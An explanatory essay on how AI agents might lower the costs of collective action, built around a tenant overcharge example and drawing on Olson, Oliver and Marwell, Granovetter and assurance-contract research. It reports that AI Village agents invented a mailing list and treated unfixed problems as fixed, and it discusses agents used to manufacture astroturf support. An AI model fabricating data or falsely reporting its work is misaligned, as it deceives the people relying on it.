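# AI Agents as Organizers of Collective Action, and the Problem of Fake Grassroots Support

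## What collective action costs and what an AI agent can take over

Collective action is what people do together to get something that none of them could easily get alone. Strikes, boycotts, petitions and class actions are forms of it. Suppose a landlord overcharges 10,000 tenants in many buildings by $200 each a year. The landlord makes $2 million a year from the overcharge and can afford lawyers to defend it. Each tenant loses $200, which a lawyer's fee would soon exceed. Together the tenants have as much at stake as the landlord, but most have never met, and many do not know that the charge is wrong or that anyone else pays it.

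The tenants have a collective action problem. Everyone in the group would gain if enough of them acted, yet each has reason not to. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) describes this as a situation in which individuals "stand to gain from cooperation but fail to do so". One reason they fail is that a tenant can leave the effort to others and still collect the refund, which economists call free riding. Another is the coordination cost, which is the time, money and effort a group spends on finding its members, informing them, reaching a decision and acting together. Talking to each of 10,000 tenants once for ten minutes would take one organizer almost 1,700 hours, or most of a working year. This cost is low for small groups because their members can talk to each other directly. Tenants usually organize through a tenant association, which reflects this. *Tenant Union Law* describes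 it as a group whose members generally live in the same building or development.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task on someone's behalf. It can search records, write to people, read their answers and choose its next step. Its principal is the person or body it acts for. An agent that works for all the tenants has 10,000 principals, each a member of the group it represents. The target is the official, agency or company that a campaign tries to influence, here the landlord. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating and contracting, but leave the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question. They write about markets, but organizing consists largely of the same three activities.

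### The steps of organizing

For the tenants, the work looks like this:

1. **Find those affected.** Which buildings does the landlord own, and who rents in them?
2. **Inform them.** Tell them about the overcharge and what they could do about it.
3. **Learn what they want.** Some may want the money back, others repairs or a longer lease.
4. **Decide.** Settle on one demand and one plan.
5. **Recruit.** Get members to commit themselves to taking part.
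6. **Schedule.** Set dates, places and roles.
7. **Negotiate.** Bargain with the landlord over terms.
8. **Check.** Make sure that members did their part and that the landlord keeps the agreement.

Software already does much of the work of finding people who share a grievance. Shelterforce's *Tech Tools Help Tenants Push Back Against Problematic Landlords* (2025) describes Who Owns What, a tool from the New York nonprofit JustFix that combines city data on more than 200,000 properties and links the buildings that one owner controls. Advocates used to do this by hand, comparing names and addresses across registrations and deeds. One organizer looking into a single building discovered that its owner controlled dozens of others. Tenants there had similar complaints and formed an association across the buildings. Their pressure brought in the state's attorney general, who in 2022 made the owner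 repay $400,000 to tenants. Who Owns What is a searchable database that covers one city, but an agent can compare records in the same way wherever they are public.

Property records name owners, but organizers also need tenants' names. *Politics, Power & Precarity* describes how a group called Housing NOW found one woman on a housing court roster and offered to help her fight eviction. Such a roster lists only people who are already in court. *Defense-favoured coordination design sketches*, a set of proposals for AI tools, suggests a broader search in which personal AI helpers would look through people's posts and chat histories, with permission, for others who share their concerns. The proposal also warns about surveillance. In the tenants' case, a landlord could use the results to identify everyone who is angry about the rent.

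The best current evidence on whether AI agents can inform people and learn what they want comes from American election campaigns. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that AI texting bots hold thousands of conversations at once, answer policy questions and record what each voter cares about. One vendor promises a reply within 30 seconds in any language. A human still writes and sends the first message in almost all cases. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) quotes a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who uses the chatbots even though he calls himself "personally pretty against AI."

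Most people ignore the texts. A partner at another vendor told NPR that 5–10% of recipients respond and that 10–20% of those go on to exchange ten or more texts. At those rates, a message to all 10,000 tenants would bring 500 to 1,000 replies and 50 to 200 long conversations. Tenants might answer more often than voters because someone owes them money, or less often because an unexpected text about a refund looks like a scam. One voter in the NPR story said she had no idea who was on the other side of such messages, and faster replies from a bot wouldn't tell her.

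Deciding is harder to hand over. *Defense-favoured coordination design sketches* proposes an AI mediator that interviews between 3 and 300 people separately, drafts a proposal, collects objections and tries again. The design has no results yet, and 300 people is far fewer than 10,000. The drafting part has experimental support. Kosters, in *AI and the Cost of Democratic Coordination*, cites Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements for a group to agree on. Across 5,734 participants, people preferred its statements to those of human mediators. He also cites an experiment in which an AI legislature that had to divide scarce resources produced a 10,000-word constitution but almost no policy. These systems are evidently better at finding words most people can accept than at settling who gets what, and the tenants will have to do both.

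AI agents have been publicly tested at length on recruiting and scheduling in the AI Village, an experiment in which they share a workspace and pursue real-world goals. In June 2025, agents that had aimed to gather 100 people for a story they had written drew 23 to a San Francisco park, according to AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event*. While organizing the event, one agent invented a 93-person mailing list, and AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* reports that all four agents then searched for it for four days.

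In their next attempts, the agents did better at desk work than at work on the ground. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* describes their effort in February 2026 to get two parks cleaned. They chose the parks from city complaint data, built a sign-up system and recruited 13 volunteers. Nobody answered their formal requests for human helpers. Much of the successful outreach came from one outsider who liked the project, spread the word on Tumblr and brought a group along. The agents' documents also gave an address three miles from the right park until one agent noticed.

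That June, newer agents planned an evening event in San Francisco, and this time they caught a wrong street address before it reached the flyers. AI Digest's *Village Echoes* describes how the agents wrote the schedule and rehearsed the program while a human organizer signed the venue's rental agreement and did the shopping. More than 70 people said they would come, and 15 came. During the event, an attendee held a coat hanger up to the camera, and three agents gave three different wrong answers about what it was. An AI model wrote both of these 2026 summaries, and both carry a warning about possible errors, so the small details may be unreliable. Better models can prevent errors like the wrong addresses, but the gap between promised and actual attendance depends on what people choose to do that evening.

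An agent can negotiate without tiring, and *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) notes that it can run thousands of negotiations at once. The paper also shows how agents can miss a deal that both sides want. If the seller's agent offers a discount only after three refusals and the buyer's agent walks away after two, they never agree. Human negotiators would probably notice and try once more.

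A deal made by an agent also needs the people it represents to honor it. Landymore (2026), in *Landlord's AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman*, relays a local television report from North Carolina about a tenant who owed $4,000. Emails from the leasing office gave her until the end of November to pay. Days later she received an eviction notice, and the office told her that its AI agent had granted the extension by mistake. She has gone to court to reverse the eviction. A landlord who bargains with the tenants' agent will similarly doubt whether 10,000 people will honor what it agrees to.

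Some disputes don't require joint bargaining. Wilkins (2026), in *Tenant Uses AI to Beat Down His Landlord in Court*, describes a London man who used AI to compile evidence and draft his case against a rent increase. A tribunal cut his rent by about $279 a month. He acted alone, under a law that gave him his own hearing, and he stood to gain far more than $200 a year. Where tenants have such a right and an agent makes the paperwork easy, some may never need to organize.

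Checking whether members have acted is easy if they cooperate. An agent can read the payment records they choose to share and remind those who have not acted. Verifying claims without exposing private data is much harder. *Defense-favoured coordination design sketches* rates it as technically difficult because the useful versions need very high reliability. Somebody also has to check the agent's work. AI Digest found that the agents in the park project often treated problems as fixed when they had not fixed them.

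### What stays with the members

An AI agent has no lease and can't be evicted, which limits what it can contribute once a campaign moves from sending messages to applying pressure. In October 2025, more than 50 tenants of a building near Kansas City, representing 64% of its occupied units, stopped paying rent. Naked Capitalism's *Tenants Find Strength in Numbers in Fight Against Financialization of Rental Housing* (2025) reports that the owner refused to negotiate and charged them late fees. An agent could have written their demands and kept the list of strikers, but the tenants would still have been charged the fees.

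The same holds for physical presence. Finding a name on the court roster was desk work that an agent could do for every case on the list. But an eviction blockade kept the woman in *Politics, Power & Precarity* in her home, and a blockade needs people who are physically there. Tenant organizers compare the leverage tenants have from withholding rent to the leverage workers have from withholding labor. Shelterforce's *Stalled in State Houses, Tenant Unions Organize Against Landlords Directly* (2026) reports that this approach won the Kentucky Tenant Union its first collectively bargained leases after months of organizing. How much agents can add therefore depends on what was holding a group back. An agent could change a great deal if tenants stay quiet because nobody has found them and done the paperwork, but much less if they stay quiet because they fear losing their homes.

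### The hope and the worry

People could almost always do better by acting together, and they fail to do so partly because coordinating takes so much time and mental effort. In *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) make the hopeful case that agents could take on some of that effort. Agents could serve as "cognitive prosthetics" that guide people through complicated choices, "shields" that detect manipulation, and "advocates" that mobilize collective power against companies or governments that overreach. An advocate could assert one person's rights, but Lazar and Cuéllar expect it to do the most good for groups. For example, a civil society organization with millions of members could use agents to consult its members, test different messages and form coalitions with the members' own agents.

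They also argue that people cannot outsource setting the agenda, forming a common will or making the final choice without losing what makes these activities worthwhile. If an agent represents someone in a discussion, they say, she has not taken part in it, and the others have not had to listen to her. People who argue face to face may also come to take each other's interests into account, a change that a calculation from their existing preferences would miss. They argue too that a decision procedure has to be simple and open enough for the losers to see how it reached its result, challenge it and have reason to accept it, and that a large neural network is too complex for that.

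Lazar and Cuéllar write about democracies. A tenant association is much less than a state, but their point about losing still applies. A tenant who voted against a rent strike and must now risk her home for it will want to see the count. On this view, an agent may find, inform and schedule the tenants and help them understand each other, but the tenants must make the decision in step four themselves.

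The worry that computing will mostly help the already powerful is older than AI agents. In *Mythinformation in the high-tech era*, Winner (1984) argued against "computer romantics", who expected the personal computer to spread information, and with it power, to everyone. He argued that information alone does not let anyone act on it. He expected large corporations to gain most, along with public bureaucracies, intelligence agencies and the military, because they were best placed to exploit each new possibility. The trend he saw was "an increase in power by those who already have a great deal of power". He granted that a society could get a more equal result if it deliberately worked for one.

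Tara Raghuveer, who directs the national Tenant Union Federation, made a similar point about housing when she told Shelterforce in 2025 that the dominant trend is landlords using technology against tenants, and that tenants are behind. Lazar and Cuéllar's partial answer is that many companies can build strong models and the cost of running them keeps falling. A tenants' group may soon pay no more than a landlord does for an agent that writes 10,000 letters. But the landlord also has the rent records, the lawyers and the money to wait, so equal access to agents could still leave tenants at a large disadvantage.

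Cheap agents can also help the stronger side pretend to be the weaker one. Suppose the city council considers a cap on rents, and the landlord pays for thousands of messages in which "tenants" ask the council to reject it. The landlord is the campaign's sponsor, which means whoever pays for or directs a campaign, openly or not. A campaign is astroturf if it is presented as spontaneous popular support but a sponsor has manufactured it or secretly directs it. The council, now the target, has to tell the landlord's messages from those of real tenants, who may have used the same software to write theirs. Kosters, who is hopeful about agents, concedes that a group with better tools may "collect more votes and less legitimacy".

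It is unclear whether agents that organize people will mainly build real power for large, scattered groups or mainly fake the appearance of support. Even an agent with real members and no hidden sponsor has to decide how to treat members who disagree, since it represents all of them. Among 10,000 tenants, some would take $100 tomorrow and give up the rest, others would hold out for the full sum, and a few would want no quarrel with their landlord.

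## Why groups with a shared interest fail to act

Suppose for now that all 10,000 tenants want a full refund and agree on how to get it. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not work for a common goal, even when they all agree on the goal and how to achieve it, unless something compels them or rewards them individually. Before the 1960s, many social scientists would have expected the tenants to act, because they assumed that groups pursue common interests much as individuals pursue their own.

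Olson's argument starts from public goods, which are benefits that nobody can feasibly withhold from some members of a group once others have them. If a court rules the overcharge illegal for every lease, the tenants who paid for the case and the tenants who ignored it get the same lower rent. Olson compared the members of such a group to firms in a competitive market. If all the firms produced less, the price would rise and they would all gain, but a single firm that cuts its output loses sales and barely moves the price.

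### One tenant's calculation

In Olson's model, a member will pay for a shared good alone only if her share of the group's gain is larger than the good's whole cost. The tenants' gain is $2 million a year, and each tenant's share is 1 in 10,000, or $200 a year. Suppose a lawyer who is sure to win charges $50,000. No tenant would pay that alone, even though the case would return 40 times its cost in a year.

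Usually the choice is whether to contribute a part. A self-interested person then contributes only if

*benefit × change in the chance of success > cost*.

Suppose one tenant's effort raises the chance of success by 1 in 10,000. Her refund would be $200, so the expected value to her of that effort is $200 ÷ 10,000, or 2 cents. If reading about the law and filling in a complaint takes $20 of her time, she can expect to lose $19.98 by helping. Yet if all 10,000 tenants did the same, the chance of success would rise from zero to certainty, and each would have given up $20 of time to get $200.

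An effort that costs her 1 cent passes the test, but the 2-cent limit is strict, because at $15 an hour it covers less than five seconds of her time. If winning also prevented nine more years of overcharges, the benefit would be $2,000 and the limit would rise to 20 cents, or 48 seconds. An agent could stay within that if it found the records, wrote the complaint and asked her only for a tap, but probably not if it asked her to find and photograph her lease.

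Olson's conclusion that people will fail to contribute is much stronger for people who consider only their own gain. He thought that even unselfish people would fail to contribute, because a contribution too small to notice helps nobody, and he compared contributing to holding back a flood with a pail. But in the tenant example, one tenant's effort is worth 2 cents to each of 10,000 people, or $200 in total. If she cared about her neighbors' money a tenth as much as her own, the $20 effort would be just worthwhile.

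Cheaper coordination also lowers only the cost of effort, and joining can carry other costs. Suppose that joining a rent strike brings a 1% chance of an eviction that would cost a household $10,000. That risk costs each striker $100 on average, on top of the $20 of effort. An agent that cuts the effort to 1 cent reduces the total from $120 to $100.01, which is still far more than the 2 cents each striker can expect to gain from their own participation. Olson noted that a labor strike similarly costs each worker his whole income until the employer settles. The risk of eviction might fall if so many tenants stopped paying that the landlord could not take them all to court, but some tenants would have to stop paying before they had that protection.

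### Group size and selective incentives

Olson argued that how well a group does depends on whether anyone's contribution makes a noticeable difference. He called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough to pay for the whole good. If a company rented 400 of the apartments for its staff, it would lose $80,000 a year to the overcharge and could profitably pay the $50,000 lawyer alone. The other tenants would benefit for free, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. In an "intermediate" group, such as six households on one floor, nobody gains enough to pay alone, but everyone can see who is helping. Such a group may succeed if its members coordinate. The 10,000 tenants are a "latent" group, in which nobody notices whether any one person contributes.

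Olson gave three reasons why larger groups are worse at acting on a shared interest. Each member gets a smaller share of the gain, a small subset of members is less likely to gain enough to justify bearing the cost alone, and the total cost of organizing is higher. AI agents directly reduce only the cost of organizing.

Olson's solution for latent groups was the selective incentive, a reward or penalty that depends on whether a person contributes. Taxes are the most familiar case. Olson pointed out that no major modern state had supported itself through voluntary contributions, despite patriotism and the obvious value of law and order. He also credited compulsory membership, more than any other factor, with keeping large national unions alive.

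A tenant association can't compel anyone to join, but it can offer benefits only to members, such as an AI agent that reads their leases and drafts their repair requests. If people could get the same help from a free chatbot, few would join for it, and the association would need to offer something scarcer, like a lawyer's time.

Someone also has to provide the incentive, and doing so benefits everyone, so members have a reason to leave that to others too. *Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory?* (2001), Oliver and Marwell's look back at their own theory and how others used it, describes this as a second collective action problem. Rewards are more efficient when a small group can provide the good for everyone, while penalties work better when nearly everyone has to cooperate, since there are then few people to punish.

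Praise and disapproval are also selective incentives, and they require few resources. Olson thought they worked mainly among people who know each other, so a large group could use them only as a federation of small ones. The tenants could form 200 building associations of 50 households each. An agent could handle the scheduling and paperwork for all 200, which would otherwise take many organizers. Neighbors in each building would notice who came to the meetings.

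### When a few people are enough

The groups that acted have often been large. In the American riots of the 1960s, for example, the size of a city's Black population was the best predictor of disorder. *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (Oliver and Marwell, 1988) cites this and similar findings about student protests as evidence against Olson's claim about size. It argues that size hurts a group only when the cost of the good rises with the number of people who share it.

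One of their examples is a university department whose members share computer terminals. A $500 terminal gives its buyer a tenth of the access she needs in a department of 10, but only a hundredth in a department of 100. So she would buy one only if she valued full access at more than $5,000 in the small department, or more than $50,000 in the large one. By contrast, lobbying for a new law costs about the same whether the law helps a thousand people or a million, so the number of other people who benefit doesn't matter to someone who would gain enough to pay for the campaign.

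In this second case, a larger group is more likely to contain someone willing to do the work. If each person has a probability *p* of being willing, the probability that a group of *n* people contains at least one willing person is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose 1 tenant in 1,000 would lead the campaign. A building with 50 tenants has about a 5% chance of having such a person. All 10,000 tenants together would include about ten, and the chance of having none is less than 1 in 10,000.

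Oliver and Marwell called the people who contribute enough to provide the good, or to get others started, the critical mass. They showed that the critical mass can be smaller in a larger group. Suppose a group wants to buy $125 of software, and its members would give an average of $5 each. If everyone gives exactly $5, it takes 25 people. If a few would give much more than the rest, it takes 15 people in a group of 100, 9 in a group of 1,000 and only 7 in a group of 10,000, because larger groups have more unusually generous members.

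These people still have to find one another. Oliver and Marwell wrote that if social ties were random, the ten people in a large city who would each give six months to a nuclear freeze campaign would probably never meet. They thought ties are usually not random, since activists go to the same events and people threatened by a new expressway live along its path. The tenants have a harder time finding one another because their buildings are scattered and the landlord may own them under different names. An agent may help them most by finding the ten willing organizers and introducing them, which is a far smaller job than persuading 10,000 people.

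Assuming that every tenant's effort raises the chance of success by 1 in 10,000 is also too simple. The relation between contributions and results, which economists call a production function, can take different shapes. In an accelerating one, each contribution adds more than the last. A rent strike probably starts this way. If the first 100 strikers together raised the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point, each striker's effort would be worth a fifth of a cent to him. That would rise to 20 cents for the 100 who joined after the first 3,000, if together they raised the chance by ten points. Oliver and Marwell found that collective action of this kind is hard to start, but that early contributors can reasonably hope to draw others in.

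In a decelerating production function, the first contributions add the most. Suppose one well-documented complaint would raise the chance of a refund by 20 percentage points because it would make the city inspect the landlord's records. The complaint would then be worth $40 to the tenant who filed it, so she would put in $20 worth of effort even if she cared only about herself. The five-hundredth complaint might add nothing. An agent that always recruited as many people as possible would waste people's time here, since one tenant with good records would be enough.

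### Why many people contribute anyway

Russell Hardin, a political scientist, showed in the 1970s that Olson's problem has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma with many players. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all of them do better if everyone cooperates than if nobody does. Experimenters can set one up with money, and *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* (Ostrom, 2000) gives an example with ten players. If one player puts 10 units into a common fund, every player receives 5. The group receives 50 units in total, but the contributor loses 5, so a player who cares only about his own payoff gives nothing.

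In practice, people who play only once usually give 40–60% of what they have. Gerald Marwell had earlier found that high school students gave much more than economic theory predicted. Of the groups he and his colleague tested, only economics graduate students behaved about as Olson expected.

Free riding spreads if nothing stops it. Contributions fall over repeated rounds, and more than 70% of players give nothing in the final round if they know it is the last. Ostrom explains this by supposing that many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute as long as they expect enough others to do so. When they see others giving less, they cut back too, which discourages the rest.

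Repetition can also support cooperation. If people expect to deal with each other for a long time, someone who free rides today may lose the others' help tomorrow. Tenants who expect to stay in their building for years therefore have more reason to cooperate than tenants who are about to move. In theory, this incentive disappears if everyone knows when the last round will be. Nobody has anything to lose by free riding in that round, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the one before it, and so on back to the first. Real players don't reason back that far. In one experiment with games of 10, 40 and 60 rounds, contributions fell more slowly in longer games.

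Groups do better still if their members can talk to and punish each other. Face-to-face conversation raises contributions substantially, even in the last round, although nobody can enforce the promises people make. Many players will also spend their own money to punish those who give too little. In experiments in the United States, Switzerland and Japan, the people who trusted others least at the start were more willing to pay for a system of punishment, and often became strong cooperators once it existed. Ostrom reports that in every known case where people have governed a shared resource themselves for several generations, they have put effort into monitoring and penalizing each other.

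An agent could keep track of who had done their part in a group far too large for neighbors to watch one another, but it might not be able to replace face-to-face conversation. In experiments, cooperation rose much less when players could signal their promises only through computer terminals than when they met. Ostrom thinks this is because people in a room hear the anger in each other's voices and see it in each other's faces. Those terminals were crude compared with today's agents, but a reminder from an agent still doesn't come from a neighbor whom a tenant will see in the elevator. The agent may do better to bring neighbors together in a room than to talk to each of them separately.

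People also act out of a sense of duty or to express their views. Olson counted guilt as a selective incentive, since only those who fail to contribute feel it, but he left moral motives out of his explanations because nobody can reliably tell why a person acted. Suppose a tenant's effect on the outcome is worth only 2 cents to her, but she would pay $5 for the satisfaction of standing up to her landlord. She stays home if taking part costs $20 and joins if an agent cuts the cost to $4. An agent that lowers the cost of taking part can therefore bring in many people with a mild sense of duty well before the cost is low enough to attract people with none.

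### What cheap communication changed

By the early 2000s, email and the web had made it so much easier to reach people that researchers asked whether Olson's theory still held. Lupia and Sin (2003), in *Which Public Goods are Endangered?*, pointed out that the theory dates from a time when such communication was hard to imagine. They argued that the new technology invalidated at least its claim that small groups have an advantage over large ones.

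Olson's reasoning helps explain how that could happen. He granted that a large group could make each contribution noticeable by publicizing it, but he knew of no organization that had done much of this beyond improving information. A website can now show 10,000 members a list of who has paid, at almost no cost. The drawback for the tenants is that their landlord may read it too.

In *Reconceptualizing Collective Action in the Contemporary Media Environment*, Bimber, Flanagin and Stohl (2005) described collective action as a step from private to public, in which people reveal an interest or concern they had kept to themselves. When that step is hard, people weigh whether to take it, and Olson's theory applies. When it takes almost no effort, as with forwarding an email, people hardly make a decision, so saying that they chose not to free ride explains little.

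The clearest example from Bimber and colleagues is from 1999, when the Libertarian Party, which had about 40,000 members in the United States, started an email campaign against a proposed change in banking privacy rules. Government agencies received about 250,000 messages, though traditional media barely covered the campaign. People forwarded the appeal to friends without giving the party their address lists, and the researchers think this was probably key to its spread. An agent that asks tenants to upload all their contacts might therefore do worse than one that gives them a message to pass on.

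Another of their cases began with one IBM employee's angry email to the chief executive about a change to the company's pensions, under the subject line "Thou shalt not steal". Colleagues forwarded it, online discussion groups formed around it, and a union organization grew out of them. Nobody had planned this at the start. Both cases show that an act that takes little effort can spread far beyond an organized group, but the researchers picked successes, so we can't tell from them how many similar emails led to nothing. By comparison, at least 90% of people who receive the recent election texts don't answer them, although answering takes only seconds.

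Bimber and colleagues also noticed that people can contribute to a campaign before it exists. Someone who posts a complaint online for her own reasons leaves a record that an organizer can find later, so she never faces a choice between helping and free riding. This makes an agent's search much more powerful, because it can draw on years of such complaints. It also means that people may be on an organizer's list without having agreed to it.

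Olson had anticipated part of this argument. He thought that voting or signing a petition takes so little effort that many people disregard the effort, and he observed that union members who would not pay dues voluntarily would readily vote to make them compulsory. He and Bimber and colleagues agree that people may do very easy things without calculating. They also agree that free riding remains a good description of more demanding actions, among which Bimber and colleagues include going to a rally. Their argument therefore applies much better to the tenants' complaint forms than to the rent strike.

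### What an agent can remove, weaken or leave in place

Both kinds of difficulty are much older than the internet. In 1740 the philosopher David Hume wrote that two neighbors can agree to drain a meadow they share, but that a thousand people cannot. A thousand would find it hard to "concert so complicated a design", and each would look for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, which quotes the passage, distinguishes coordination problems, in which people lack information, from collective action problems, in which their interests conflict. Two friends who agree to meet "at the cathedral" and go to different cathedrals have a coordination problem, which one message would solve.

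AI agents can remove much of Hume's first difficulty, because they can do most of the work of searching, informing people and scheduling. Labor is then no longer the main limit, but the difficulty disappears only where records exist and people read what the agent sends.

AI agents reduce free riding but don't eliminate it. An agent can make some contributions so easy that people don't bother to avoid them, and it can show who has contributed. It can also find the few people who will do far more than their share. But somebody still has to testify, pay the court fees or spend evenings in meetings, and each person gains by leaving these jobs to someone else.

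The risk of eviction remains, and so does distrust. A tenant who is willing to strike if 3,000 others do has to believe that they will. A pledge that binds her only if enough others sign it would help, but she would still have to trust the count. The AI Village's invented mailing list gives her good reason to ask for proof when an agent tells her that 3,000 neighbors have signed up.

Conflicts of interest can also remain even when communication is perfect. The tenants may all prefer a joint campaign to none but disagree over whether to demand refunds or repairs. Game theorists call this mixture of shared and opposed interests a battle of the sexes, after a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainment. An agent can tell the tenants how they are divided, but those who want repairs will still want them. Better information can even help split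 the group. If the landlord offers $100 to anyone who drops the claim by Friday, an agent that promptly informs all 10,000 tenants will also inform those who need $100 this week, and some of them may take it.

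## How conditional pledges can start joint action

A tenant may want to join a rent strike if 3,000 others do, but keep paying rent because she doubts they will. She lacks assurance, which is a different problem from free riding. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) defines a person's threshold as the number of others who must act before she does. At that number, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for her. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than tenured teachers, because being one of a few strikers is riskier for them. Tenants on monthly leases probably have higher thresholds than those on long leases for the same reason.

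### How one person can stop a crowd

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 take part. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break the window, but nobody would join. Granovetter noted that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical.

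In general, let *r(t)* be the share of the group that has joined by time *t*, and *F(x)* the share whose threshold is *x* or less. Then

*r(t + 1) = F(r(t))*,

and the process stops when *F(r) = r*. The altered crowd stops at one person, but a turnout of 100 would also be stable, since everyone would then see 99 others acting. The economist Thomas Schelling was working on similar models at about the same time. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, his main finding was that one group can have several such stable outcomes. A low turnout therefore doesn't show that people are content.

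People may also hide their discontent. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, argued that people who come to dislike their government tend to conceal it while the opposition looks weak, which he called preference falsification. A minor event that makes the opposition look slightly larger can then cause a government that seems unshakeable to lose its support. The 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised both the governments and the protesters. Tenants who fear their landlord may likewise tell everyone in the building that they have no complaints. An agent that asks each tenant privately could learn more than an organizer who asks for a show of hands in the lobby.

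Besides learning what people want, an agent needs to make their willingness to act common knowledge, which means that each person knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Suppose Ana and Ben would each withhold rent only if the other did. An agent tells Ana in private that Ben is willing, and tells Ben in private that Ana is. Ana still doesn't know that Ben has heard about her. He may expect her to pay and therefore pay too, so it is safer for her to pay. If the agent instead tells them both in the same conversation, each knows that the other has heard, which removes this doubt.

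In *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action*, Chwe modeled people who tell each other their thresholds through a social network. He found that the common knowledge they need forms in cliques, where everyone is linked to everyone else, and that bandwagon models like Granovetter's exaggerate how fragile collective action is. The altered crowd suggests why. If the two people with threshold 2 can talk to each other, they can agree to join the window-breaker together. Each then has two companions, and the other 97 follow. So a building where the neighbors all know each other may be a better place to start a strike than a mailing list of the same size.

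### Matching the pledges

An agent could do this for a whole group, including people who have never met:

1. Ask each member privately how many others would have to act before she would.
2. Sort the answers from lowest to highest. A turnout of *k* people works if the *k*-th lowest answer is at most *k* − 1, because each participant will have *k* − 1 companions.
3. Pick the largest turnout that works.
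4. Announce it to everyone at once and release the pledges together, so that nobody has to go first.

In the altered crowd, the sorted answers are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 99. A turnout of one works, but a turnout of two doesn't, because the second person wants two companions and would have one. Every turnout from 3 to 100 works. The agent announces 100, the most demanding person gets the 99 companions he asked for, and all 100 people act, even though their wishes are the same as when only one of them acted.

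A member who sincerely wants to join once enough others do has no reason to lie to the agent about how many she needs. If she gave a lower number, the agent might call on her to act with too few companions, and if she gave a higher one, it might leave her out of an action she wanted to join. The procedure gives such members assurance that enough others will join them, but it doesn't prevent free riding, because someone who would rather let the others take the risk can say that she needs 9,999 companions.

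It also can't create willingness that isn't there. If someone who will never act replaces the person with threshold 50 in the original crowd, the largest turnout that works is 50. The 49 people with higher thresholds all stay home, because every larger turnout falls one person short. An agent could still tell the organizers that one more recruit with a threshold of 50 or less would bring in the other 49, which they couldn't know without the list of thresholds.

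### Paying people if the plan fails

A conditional pledge is a promise to act that binds only if enough others promise too. Economists call it an assurance contract. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, explains it with a town that needs a dike six feet high to stop a flood. Anything lower is useless. One resident's payoffs look like this:

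| | Others don't help | Others help |
|---|---|---|
| **She helps** | −100 | 900 |
| **She doesn't help** | 0 | 950 |

She has a reason to stay home whether or not the others help, because she would waste her effort if they don't and gGains 50 by free riding if they do. Suppose the mayor promises to begin work only if enough people come to the town hall. This removes the resident's possible loss of 100, but she can still gain by free riding. The mayor could go further and begin only if every resident agrees. Nobody could then free ride, and it would be rational for everyone to help if they expected the others to. It would also be rational for everyone to stay home if they expected even one person to refuse, since even the walk to the town hall would be wasted.

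Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter use assurance contracts, which refund backers if a project misses its target. Good projects can still fail when people expect them to, as Marginal Revolution's *Better Crowdfunding* (2021) points out. Tabarrok's solution was the dominant assurance contract, which pays a bonus to everyone who pledged if the target is missed. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives his simplest example. A public good costs $800 and is worth $100 to each of ten people, and the organizer asks each of them for $80. Say the bonus is $5 and the plan needs all ten. A person who pledges gains $20 if the other nine also pledge and $5 if they don't. Pledging is better for her whatever the others do, so it is a dominant strategy. If everyone reasons this way, the organizer never has to pay a bonus.

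Pledging is each tenant's best choice here, whatever the others do, because the plan needs everybody, but no plan that needs all 10,000 tenants will succeed. Suppose instead that the tenants need 2,500 pledges of $20 to hire their $50,000 lawyer, and that everyone who pledges gets a $2 bonus if fewer than 2,500 do. A tenant who expects the plan to fail will pledge to get the $2. A tenant who thinks hers might be the 2,500th pledge will also make it, because her $20 would win her a $200 refund. But a tenant who is sure that 2,500 others will pledge does best to keep her $20. Somebody also has to put up almost $5,000 to cover the bonuses.

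Tabarrok's result weakens further when the organizer doesn't know how much each person values the good. In one version of his model, values are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, and the most profitable contract for a large group succeeds only half the time, even if the good costs nothing to produce. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that such contracts can't raise much money in most realistic conditions, because it is hard to find many people who value a good above some minimum. Its author thinks that advanced AI might predict people's values better. In the overcharge case, an agent would have little to predict, because the leases show how much each tenant is owed.

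### How pledges have worked with people

Refund bonuses have helped groups fund shared projects in the laboratory. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, gave groups of ten people two minutes to fund projects that cost 300 experimental dollars and were worth about 600 to the group. Without bonuses, groups that didn't contribute early didn't contribute later either, and they usually missed the target by a wide margin. A 20% bonus for pledges made in the first minute made projects more than 1.5 times as likely to be funded. People kept contributing in the second minute, when new pledges no longer earned a bonus. Bonuses for the full two minutes also helped, but they caused a rush of contributions at the end that sometimes fell short of the target.

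A newer experiment comes closer to a strike, because people who held out could earn more than people who joined. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes a game in which several owners had to agree to sell before any sale went through. By the second half of the sessions, groups with a refund bonus reached the required number nearly twice as often as groups without one.

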